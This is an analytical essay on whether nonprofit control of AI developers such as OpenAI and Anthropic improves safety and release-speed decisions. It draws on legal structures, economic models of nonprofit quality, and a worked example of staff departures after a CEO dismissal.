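# Whether nonprofit control of a for-profit AI developer improves its decisions on safety and deployment speed

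## What nonprofit control means and how its effect could be judged

A nonprofit controls an AI company when it has the legal power to choose and remove the company's directors, or to approve its decisions. The main example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is still controlled by one, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a related arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have neither arrangement.

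The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped that such arrangements would make a company more careful with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. People who have studied the question disagree about whether they do. Some think nonprofit control helps, because directors who owe investors nothing will accept delays and costs that an ordinary board would refuse. Others think it changes little, because a developer's need for capital, staff and a competitive position determines its decisions whatever the board's legal form. A third group thinks it does harm, because directors with no money at stake and nobody to answer to make worse decisions than the people they overrule.

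### The legal parts

A nonprofit may charge for its work, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but the nondistribution constraint bars it from giving that surplus to the people who run or fund it. The management scholar Ebrahim says in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that outside investors in a charity-owned business can take a share of the business's profits, but typically get no seat on the charity's board and no vote in choosing it, since that would be a conflict of interest.

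The constraint stops directors from taking the surplus for themselves, but they can still want the nonprofit itself to grow richer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on a new tax filing, puts the OpenAI Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $14 million at the start of that year. Nearly all of the new wealth is shares, or rights to shares, in the company that the Foundation controls. So a director with no personal stake in OpenAI still oversees an endowment that rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

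Directors of any corporation owe it a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of care and loyalty. In an ordinary company, directors owe that loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and in a charity they owe it to the charity's purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh other interests alongside returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As Ebrahim notes, the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the results. PBC status therefore gives directors legal cover to be cautious but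 does little to require caution.

Nonprofit control also gives a public official a role in holding the developer to its mission. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties to them, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) are too numerous and scattered to police it. If any member of the public could sue, charities would spend much of their time defending lawsuits. American states therefore give the job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who acts for the public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan to drop nonprofit control, argues that attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits but not of public benefit corporations (PBCs), so if a PBC with no nonprofit above it grossly disregarded its mission, only its shareholders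 would have recourse.

Private parties have a hard time enforcing a nonprofit's mission in the attorney general's place. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it for $150 billion, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. A federal jury rejected the case because Musk had sued too late, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

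### OpenAI's original design

For its first three years, OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the mission first. OpenAI (2019) announced their solution, a "capped-profit" subsidiary named OpenAI LP, organized as a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which manages the business, and investors and employees were the limited partners, who share in the returns without running it.

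The cap was the most each limited partner could receive, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake returned $3 billion in total, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. The 100-fold cap was not a general rule, though it is often taken for one. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, says that OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apparently described the cap in 2021 as being in single digits.

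This kind of cap on investors' returns does little to slow a company down, because until returns reach the cap, investors have the same incentives as those in any other start-up. The cap determined who would receive profits above that limit, and any restraint on the company's conduct had to come from the board.

On paper, the board had considerable power. The partnership's first fiduciary obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came before their own financial stake, and the paperwork stated this prominently at the start. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors,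 including Altman, worked for the company. OpenAI's leaders also said they were willing to merge with an organisation that shared their values, even for no payout, if that would avoid a race in which safety was neglected.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which does not cap investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and, through a safety committee, to halt a model's release.

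### Who controls which developer

The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI Group comes from special voting rights, not from its 26% stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, these rights, which only the Foundation holds, let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% when the restructuring closed, can appoint none. Ebrahim therefore confuses ownership with control when he infers from the Foundation's stake that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Not For Private Gain does identify a real limit on the Foundation's power, since a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

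Other AI developers also have a gap between financial stakes and voting power. Anthropic's trust has no economic stake in the company, yet its single special share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Insiders at Alphabet, Google's parent, cast 58.9% of the votes with 6.9% of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through a class of shares with extra votes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts this arrangement among the models for Anthropic's own share structure.

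Musk's position at xAI is the furthest from nonprofit control. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he would be able to elect the entire board. He held 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX went public in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of one class of shares can remove him, and he controls that class, so a group of fund overseers quoted in Fortune (2026) concluded that nobody can fire him without his own vote.

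The table gives the position in December 2026, with OpenAI's 2019 design for comparison.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Directors' duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Capped-profit partnership | No separate board: the nonprofit's board was in charge | The mission first |
| OpenAI, now | PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
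| Anthropic | PBC, publicly traded | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; the co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes, for the rest | A balance |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, publicly traded | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes | The company and its shareholders |
| Meta | Publicly traded company | Mark Zuckerberg | The company and its shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, publicly traded | Elon Musk | The company and its shareholders |

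Ordinary shareholders do not pick the board of any developer in this table. The alternative to nonprofit control among these developers is a founder whom ordinary shareholders cannot remove, although people often defend or attack nonprofit control as if the alternative were a company that bends to the stock market. Such a founder is free to put safety, or anything else, ahead of profit. A nonprofit adds a group of people who do not share in the profits and who can remove the person in charge. Even that power can be indirect. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to act through the directors it elects.

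### Speed, sacrifice and mission

Asking whether nonprofit control makes a developer "better" runs together several outcomes that can move in different directions.

Speed is the simplest to observe. It covers how fast a company develops new models and how soon it releases them, and most of the evidence consists of dates.

Release dates alone don't measure how much a company gives up for safety. Two developers could release equally capable models on the same day, even if one had used a fifth of its computing power for safety research, let outsiders test the model for weeks and turned down lucrative customers, while the other had done none of this.

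Whether a company fulfils its mission is a broader question still, and the answer depends on how the company words the mission. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Philanthropy counts towards that mission, so the OpenAI Foundation's grants of about $41 million in 2025 may be a step towards it, but they are not evidence of how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

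The wording of a mission can also change. Ebrahim found that OpenAI's 2022 tax form gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", without any need to generate a financial return, and that the 2024 form dropped both phrases. He reads this as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. But the newer wording is almost identical to what OpenAI published in March 2019, when it added that it would pursue the goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI, so the tax form is weak evidence that its priorities have changed. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it is hard to hold boards to a commitment that their mission does not state.

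Speed and safety are linked, but less closely than talk of "slowing down" suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for delay in a September 2026 essay. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A year of merely waiting would do little to reduce the risk. Amodei was also addressing the whole industry, not one firm acting alone.

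Delaying a release can also make things less safe. If a new model resists misuse much better than the one customers already have, every month of delay keeps the worse model in use. Anthropic claims more generally in its share filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" at the company. A firm that sells capability has an interest in believing this, but it may still be true of some models. So even if someone established that nonprofit-controlled developers release more slowly, that alone would not show that they are safer.

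### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of nonprofit control is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done under a different form of control. Nobody can observe what it would have done. The usual solution is to compare many similar companies with and without nonprofit control, but there is only one frontier developer under a nonprofit and one other with a trust.

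Anthropic and Meta also did not get their structures at random. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, traces its origins to the founders' deep commitment to social good. The seven founders had left OpenAI in 2020 to pursue their own approach to AI safety. If Anthropic turns out to be more careful than Meta, the trust may be the reason, or the founders may simply have wanted both a trust and a careful company. Comparing the two companies cannot separate these explanations while the founders are still in charge.

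Following a single company through time looks more promising, since the founders stay roughly the same while the structure changes, but at OpenAI other things changed too. OpenAI's leaders created the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 because they had decided to scale up much faster than they had planned. OpenAI LP then employed around 100 people and focused on research, not commercial products. Whatever OpenAI did differently afterwards could result from the new structure, the new money, or the ambition that led its leaders to seek both.

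Secrecy makes the effect of nonprofit control harder to judge. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its profit caps, and that a non-public document from September 2024 apparently sets out the powers its safety committee had before the restructuring. Even less was known about Anthropic's trust before the company filed to sell shares. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports finding only three public sources on the trust and being unable to work out what one key provision meant. A board's record of never blocking a release is also ambiguous, because the directors may be inattentive or the managers may have stopped proposing things the directors would block.

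### What could still count as evidence

An event is evidence that nonprofit control affects decisions to the extent that we would not expect it if the board's legal form made no difference. Statements of intent are mostly weak evidence. Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but companies put such warnings in share filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one would appear whether or not the directors meant to act on it. A postponed release is slightly better evidence, but a company without nonprofit control might also postpone a faulty model to protect its reputation.

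Open conflict is much stronger evidence. When the directors want one thing and the chief executive, the staff or the investors want another, the outcome shows who has power, as in the November 2023 dispute between OpenAI's board and Altman. Negotiations over structure are also informative, since investors who pay to weaken a nonprofit's rights presumably expect those rights to harm their interests. A record of a safety committee ordering a delay that management opposed would be better evidence than either, because it would connect the legal power directly to a decision about a model. Sworn testimony and documents that courts or regulators force organizations to release deserve more trust than company announcements.

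Other industries have more firms to compare than AI does. Many nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes do much the same work, and foundations have long controlled big companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. With this many firms, researchers can begin to separate the effect of the owner from that of the founder's character. Applying the findings to AI is a large extrapolation, because AI companies, unlike care homes and breweries, are racing one another to build a technology that they think could be catastrophic.

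## The case that nonprofit control makes a developer more careful

People who think nonprofit control makes an AI developer more careful expect profit and safety to conflict at some point. A developer may have to choose between releasing a model that would earn billions and holding it back for months of testing. They think directors with no duty to investors are more likely to wait.

### What its supporters say

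Much of the case appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI staff. The letter draws heavily on what OpenAI's leaders used to say. In 2017 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2023 he recalled that OpenAI had chosen the capped-profit design because it thought too little would happen at a nonprofit and too much at a for-profit.

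When OpenAI announced that design in 2019, its leaders said they were committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. They also expected that, if they succeeded, OpenAI would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. If they were right, the temptation to put money first would grow as its technology advanced, which is a good reason to adopt a binding structure early.

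The letter's central argument is that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI goes well, which is a different goal from building it. Under the OpenAI Charter, helping somebody else achieve the mission counts as fulfilling it. The Charter also contains a "stop-and-assist" commitment that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Investors in an ordinary company would see this as giving the market to a rival.

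Twelve former OpenAI employees made the same point in April 2025, when they asked a federal court to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They argued that shareholders in control of the company would want it to "race ahead to catch up" in exactly the situation where the Charter requires it to stop. They also said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people worried about AI safety, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm’s for-profit transition* reports that the brief describes a staff meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight critical to putting safety ahead of short-term gain. The court refused the brief without testing these claims because factual assertions did not help with the legal questions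 before it, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*.

One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, said in a sworn statement that the Charter was a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff and put no real check on the company. Markov still wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

The open letter has a similar difficulty. It lists things OpenAI reportedly did wrong, including rushing safety tests to meet a release date and breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI safety. The signatories use the list to argue that humanity has no special reason to want OpenAI to win the race. But OpenAI did this while the nonprofit had full control of the business, so the list is also evidence that nonprofit control did not prevent it.

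Page Hedley, a former employee who helped lead the campaign, replies that things would get worse without nonprofit control. Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* quotes Hedley's prediction that the incentives to rush would grow and nobody would be left who could tell the company no. Hedley may be right, but the lapses on the list can't show it, because they aren't evidence of what OpenAI would have done without a nonprofit.

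### Contract failure

The economic argument for this view dates to 1980, when the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure". As *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises the theory, sellers in some industries know much more than buyers about the quality of what they sell, and the nonprofit form reassures buyers that the seller will not cut corners.

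In child care, for example, parents pay in advance and cannot watch the staff all day. An owner who replaces good carers with cheaper ones keeps the savings, while a nonprofit's manager cannot keep them and so has less reason to do it. Parents who understand this may prefer the nonprofit even at a higher price.

Customers cannot easily check much of the safety work at an AI company. They can find out whether a model writes working code, but it is harder to find out how thoroughly the developer looked for dangerous capabilities, or whether it fixed the problems its testers found. A developer that skimps on this work saves time and money, and the product looks the same to customers.

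The market may not reward a careful AI developer even if everyone trusts it. Most of the people whom a catastrophic AI failure would hurt are not the developer's customers, and a customer may well prefer a model that is released sooner with less testing. In child care, by contrast, the parents who cannot check the quality of the care are also the people paying for it.

Hansmann accepted a related limit in a reply to a critic, writing that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that depend on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further, confining the idea to donors. OpenAI's early donors, who gave it $130.5 million, fit the theory well. So do its early recruits, who committed years of work without being able to verify in advance that OpenAI would pursue its mission. The theory applies less to people who pay for ChatGPT.

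### A model of the incentive

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model. The model builds on the economics of incomplete contracts, a field that Oliver Hart, a signatory of the open letter, helped create.

In the model, a firm sells one unit of a good at price P and only then chooses its quality, q. No court can verify the quality, so the buyer has no remedy if it is poor. Producing the good costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. Whoever runs the firm also suffers a personal loss, b, perhaps a bad conscience or a damaged reputation, for every unit by which quality falls short of a standard, q*.

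A for-profit owner keeps the surplus as cash, and so chooses the quality that maximises

P − c(q) − b(q* − q).

The buyer has already paid, so P is fixed. Each extra unit of quality has a marginal cost of c'(q) and spares the owner b, so the owner raises quality until c'(q) = b.

A nonprofit's manager cannot take the cash. The surplus can only go on perquisites such as better offices or longer holidays, and the manager values a dollar spent this way at d, which is less than 1. The manager maximises

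d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

and stops where d × c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Because d is below 1, b/d is larger than b. Marginal cost rises with quality, so the nonprofit's quality is higher.

Suppose that c(q) = q²/2, so the marginal cost is q, and that b = 1. The for-profit owner chooses a quality of 1. If d = 0.5, the nonprofit's manager chooses 1/0.5 = 2. At a quality of 1, further improvement costs a dollar per unit. The owner counts the whole dollar as a loss and stops, while the manager counts only 50 cents of it and continues until improvement costs two dollars per unit. Quality doubles, and the production cost quadruples from 0.5 to 2.

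The manager in this example is no kinder than the owner, since b is 1 for both. But quality depends only on the ratio of b to d, so a for-profit owner with a stronger conscience (b = 2, d = 1) would also choose a quality of 2. Someone who saw only the quality could not tell whether the legal form or the person in charge was responsible for it. Comparisons between Anthropic and Meta have the same problem.

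The model also gives a reason to doubt that a very profitable company will stay under nonprofit control. A selfish founder chooses nonprofit status when the gain from buyers' trust exceeds the loss from taking the profit as perquisites instead of cash. That loss is a fraction 1 − d of the profit. If buyers in the example will pay two dollars more for each unit of quality they expect, the founder prefers nonprofit status only while the nonprofit's profit is below three dollars. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits, and that nonprofit status reassures buyers only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and keep the money. OpenAI's leaders expected enormous profits, and in December 2024 they proposed to end nonprofit control.

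### Do the people in charge really care less about money?

The model's result depends on d being well below 1 for whoever makes the decision. The table holds b at 1 and shows how quickly the effect shrinks as d rises toward 1.

| Value of a dollar of surplus to the decision-maker (d) | Quality chosen | Production cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
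| 1 (a for-profit owner) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Staff who own equity in an AI company value its surplus much as any other owner does, and they push the company to do the same. OpenAI's 2019 design deliberately offered staff equity like that of a start-up. Staff also run the safety tests and write the reports that directors read.

Glaeser argues in an essay on nonprofit governance that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, and he finds signs that elite workers have captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He thinks competition is probably why all of them still do their basic jobs reasonably well. But engineers who capture an AI company and own shares in it have reason to want a higher share price, whereas professors who capture a university will presumably spend its surplus on things they like, such as research.

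Directors can have similar interests. A director who owns part of a company that sells computing power to OpenAI gains when OpenAI grows, even without owning OpenAI shares. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI counts some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations, and that the board of OpenAI Group decides for itself who is independent. The coalition also worries about the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, a right to additional shares that takes effect only if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant rewards the Foundation for growth, which could bias its safety committee towards speed.

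Glaeser and Shleifer show that donations raise a nonprofit's quality, because a manager with plenty to spend cares less about the next dollar. By that logic, the Foundation's great wealth should make its directors more willing to give up profit. But that wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, so a decision that badly hurts the company puts much of the existing endowment at risk, as well as future income.

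*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, because their managers also gain from poor quality, which takes less effort. This weakens the Glaeser–Shleifer result without overturning it. Suppose each unit of quality requires effort worth e from the person in charge. The for-profit's owner then raises quality until c'(q) = b − e, and the nonprofit's manager until c'(q) = (b − e)/d. With e = 0.5, quality in the example falls to 0.5 for the for-profit and 1 for the nonprofit. The nonprofit remains ahead, but if e is as large as b, neither provides any quality. This could easily happen on a safety committee of part-time directors, because questioning the evidence behind a release takes much more work than approving the release.

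Reputation might also substitute for nonprofit status. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extends the model to repeated sales and finds that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain a reputation for quality. AI developers do sell to the same customers repeatedly. But reputation disciplines a seller only if buyers eventually discover bad work, and if that work caused a catastrophe, they would discover it too late.

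Supporters of nonprofit control can reasonably reply to the worry about equity that d has to be low only for the people who make the final decisions. OpenAI's 2019 rule that kept directors with financial stakes out of certain votes followed this principle. Glaeser and Shleifer expect the form to work better under a board of donors, or of people who don't value perquisites. The open letter asks for a majority of directors with no direct or indirect interest in the company, and for a board with its own staff and budget. As for employees, Hwang and Lund argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose can align them and replace monitoring by shareholders, which would mean a higher b in the model.

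This reply narrows the claim considerably, because the benefit now depends on both the legal form and directors who have no stake in the company, have enough time, and can learn what the staff know.

### The legal argument

Supporters also argue that careful directors need legal protection from investors, which OpenAI's 2019 design gave them. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash* (2025) notes that the company did not have to pursue profits or pay its investors anything. The board could therefore give up a lucrative product for safety without breaching any duty to investors, who had accepted these terms when they invested.

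The nonprofit's directors had both permission and a duty to be loyal to the mission. The open letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, which held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. A transaction that clearly threatens that purpose is not legally binding, even if directors with no personal interest in it approved it.

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, by contrast, shareholders can sue if they think the company gave profit too little weight. Large shareholders can also sue to enforce the public benefit, but a May follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) found no reported case of this in the more than ten years since Delaware passed its law. So only shareholders can go to court over how the company weighs profit against public benefit, and most of them would gain if it favoured profit.

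The coalition probably overstates the importance of such lawsuits. American courts usually defer to directors' business judgement, so investors who sued to force the release of a particular model would be unlikely to win against almost any company. Investors have more effective ways to apply pressure, such as voting out directors or refusing to provide more money.

The follow-up letter is more persuasive on why the power to dismiss directors is not enough. If a nonprofit dismisses a company director for putting profit ahead of safety, the replacement has the same legal duty to balance the two and, facing the same facts, may feel bound to make the same choice. The coalition therefore wanted the company's founding document to put the mission first, and the attorneys general secured this for safety and security decisions.

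The attorneys general have authority over a developer only as far as its nonprofit does. Tyler Whitmer, a former commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, explains in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the attorneys general had power over all of OpenAI while the nonprofit managed the whole company, and would have lost most of it if the nonprofit had become a minority shareholder. In the model, a director who might have to answer to an attorney general has a higher b, because careless work carries a legal risk. But an attorney general finds it as hard as a customer does to detect skimped safety work, and the threat is weak unless the attorney general uses the power to ask questions.

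Whitmer considers the final terms much better than OpenAI's original proposal but worse than what OpenAI should have been. He is unsure whether the safety committee will use its power, because its four part-time members would have to block products worth billions despite pressure from the company and investors such as Microsoft.

### What we should observe if this view is right

When a nonprofit board and a chief executive disagree about safety, the board should win at least sometimes, and its decision should last. The safety committee should sometimes demand a delay or further tests that management did not want. Whitmer would look earlier for signs that the committee is equipped to do this, such as its own staff and more independent directors with expertise in AI safety. Those signs would be encouraging, although a well-staffed committee can still approve everything.

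If nonprofit control restrains a developer, investors should want to weaken it, and should demand better terms where they cannot. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI said in a court filing that investors in its recent funding rounds had insisted on conditions that would free them from some commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. However, OpenAI cited its unfamiliar caps on profit, which investors would dislike whoever controlled the board. As noted in the open letter itself, OpenAI never explained why simplifying the capital structure required ending nonprofit control.

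If this argument is right, a developer is also likely to become less careful as more of the people involved acquire a financial stake, even if the nonprofit's formal powers stay the same. OpenAI would have been more careful as a small laboratory than after it had thousands of employees with equity. Since October 2025, it would have been most careful in decisions about safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission, and less careful in matters such as lobbying, where they may also consider profit.

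The largest differences between nonprofit-controlled developers and others should be in work that outsiders cannot see. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that quality that is hard to write into a contract is also hard for researchers to measure, and suggest this is one reason some studies found no difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Similarly, two AI developers could publish similar safety reports even if one had done far more testing. Because a supporter could use this to explain away any disappointing comparison, the fairest test is hidden conduct that later becomes public. The broken promise on computing power is one such case, and it counts against the view that nonprofit control makes a developer more careful.

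## The case that capital, staff and rivals decide whatever the board's legal form

A nonprofit that controls an AI company has legal rights over its directors, contracts and property. But the company can still lose much of what makes it valuable, because researchers can resign, suppliers own much of the computing power, and investors can refuse to provide more money. Some people therefore think that formal control has little effect on what an AI company does. In lecture slides on AI and company law, Gadinis (2026) makes the milder claim that legal form gives directors more freedom to choose but never guarantees what they will choose.

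Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the former directors who tried to use OpenAI's nonprofit control, have come to doubt it. They voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he returned within days. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that profit incentives were shaping how AI companies behave and that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" would not serve the public good without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). They still stood by the dismissal, BGR reports.

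In a November 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Toner said she would certainly vote to dismiss Altman again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position, and that she wants different structures with more people involved. So Toner doubts that companies can govern themselves, but she still thinks a board should be willing to use its powers.

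The law professor Roberto Tallarita reached a similar view within weeks of the dismissal, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell explains one of its lessons: however strictly a company constrains itself, it can still lose its talent and knowledge to a company without those constraints. Microsoft's plan to hire Altman was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

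Tallarita also expects tightly constrained companies to have trouble raising money. He thinks that even if lawyers could write a perfect contract to stop a company pursuing profit, investors would prefer companies with vaguer commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums, which seems to be evidence against him unless investors invested because they expected the constraints to have little effect.

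### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 to describe how public companies shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their argument and adapts it to AI.

Hart and Zingales imagine a "clean" company with many small shareholders. A bidder offers a good price for the shares because it could earn more by making the company "dirty", for example by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but one small holding will not decide the outcome, so the shareholder feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who expect such a bid make the company dirty themselves, because a bidder then has nothing to gain by replacing them. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so they can make the same choice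 without the threat of a bid.

Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance by giving it to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. The chapter argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people, because the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. Unlike shareholders, who can sell their shares if they are unhappy, superstakeholders can bring the company to a halt.

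The drift usually begins with the founders' need for money, which led OpenAI to take on investors in 2019. Venture capitalists spread their money over many start-ups, hoping that one or two will succeed spectacularly, so they have a reason to encourage risky strategies.

Staff come to favour growth because start-ups, which have little cash, pay them partly in shares. An employee on salary alone has good reason to want a stable company, since a reckless one may fail and leave them without a job. Shares let staff profit if a risk succeeds, and AI researchers also have little reason to fear unemployment. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of staff shares about a year apart. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, points out in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the nonprofit's own employees had moved to the for-profit,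 which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit.

A large technology company can be an AI developer's investor, supplier and potential replacement at the same time. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was reportedly in cloud computing credits, and the chapter quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft's share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, so the company had a reason to want the dispute over quickly.

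The chapter's account of OpenAI is openly speculative. Staff who wanted Altman back may have cared about their shares, but they may also have admired him or distrusted a board that had explained so little. Not all staff favour growth. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. OpenAI later dismissed Wang and two colleagues. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The signatories appealed to the government, which suggests that they did not expect their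 own companies to slow down alone.

The chapter deals with private companies, but Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. Employees who sell their shares have less reason to care about the next rise in price. The hostile bidder Hart and Zingales describe is also no threat to Anthropic, because the company's co-founders hold a majority of the votes.

### When a dismissal backfires: an example with invented numbers

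A board that dismisses its chief executive cannot make the staff stay. Suppose a board thinks its chief executive is careless and estimates a 60% chance that advanced AI turns out well if the board does nothing. Dismissing the chief executive raises the chance to 70% if all the staff stay, but lowers it to 40% if they all leave and continue their work at a company with no duty to the mission.

Assume that each employee matters equally. If a share *s* of the staff stays, the chance of a good outcome, in percent, is

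40 + 30*s*.

The board breaks even when this equals 60, which happens when *s* is two-thirds. If more than a third of the staff leave, the board would have done better to keep the chief executive, even though its distrust was justified.

The same result holds more generally. Let G be the gain from a dismissal that everyone accepts (10 points here) and L the loss from one that drives everyone away (20 points). The share of staff who must stay is

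*s** = L / (G + L).

When a dismissal can do far more harm than good, the board needs almost everyone to stay.

Owning shares makes employees more likely to leave. Suppose each employee owns shares worth E million dollars, the dismissal would halve their value, and the other company offers to replace the shares at their old price. Staying then costs each employee E/2 million dollars. Suppose also that employees care about the mission, and that the most they would give up to stay ranges evenly from nothing to $3 million. The fraction who stay is then 1 − E/6.

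| Shares per employee | Cost of staying | Staff who stay | Chance of a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 100% | 70% |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | 83% | 65% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 67% | 60% |
| $4 million | $2 million | 33% | 50% |
| $6 million | $3 million | 0% | 40% |

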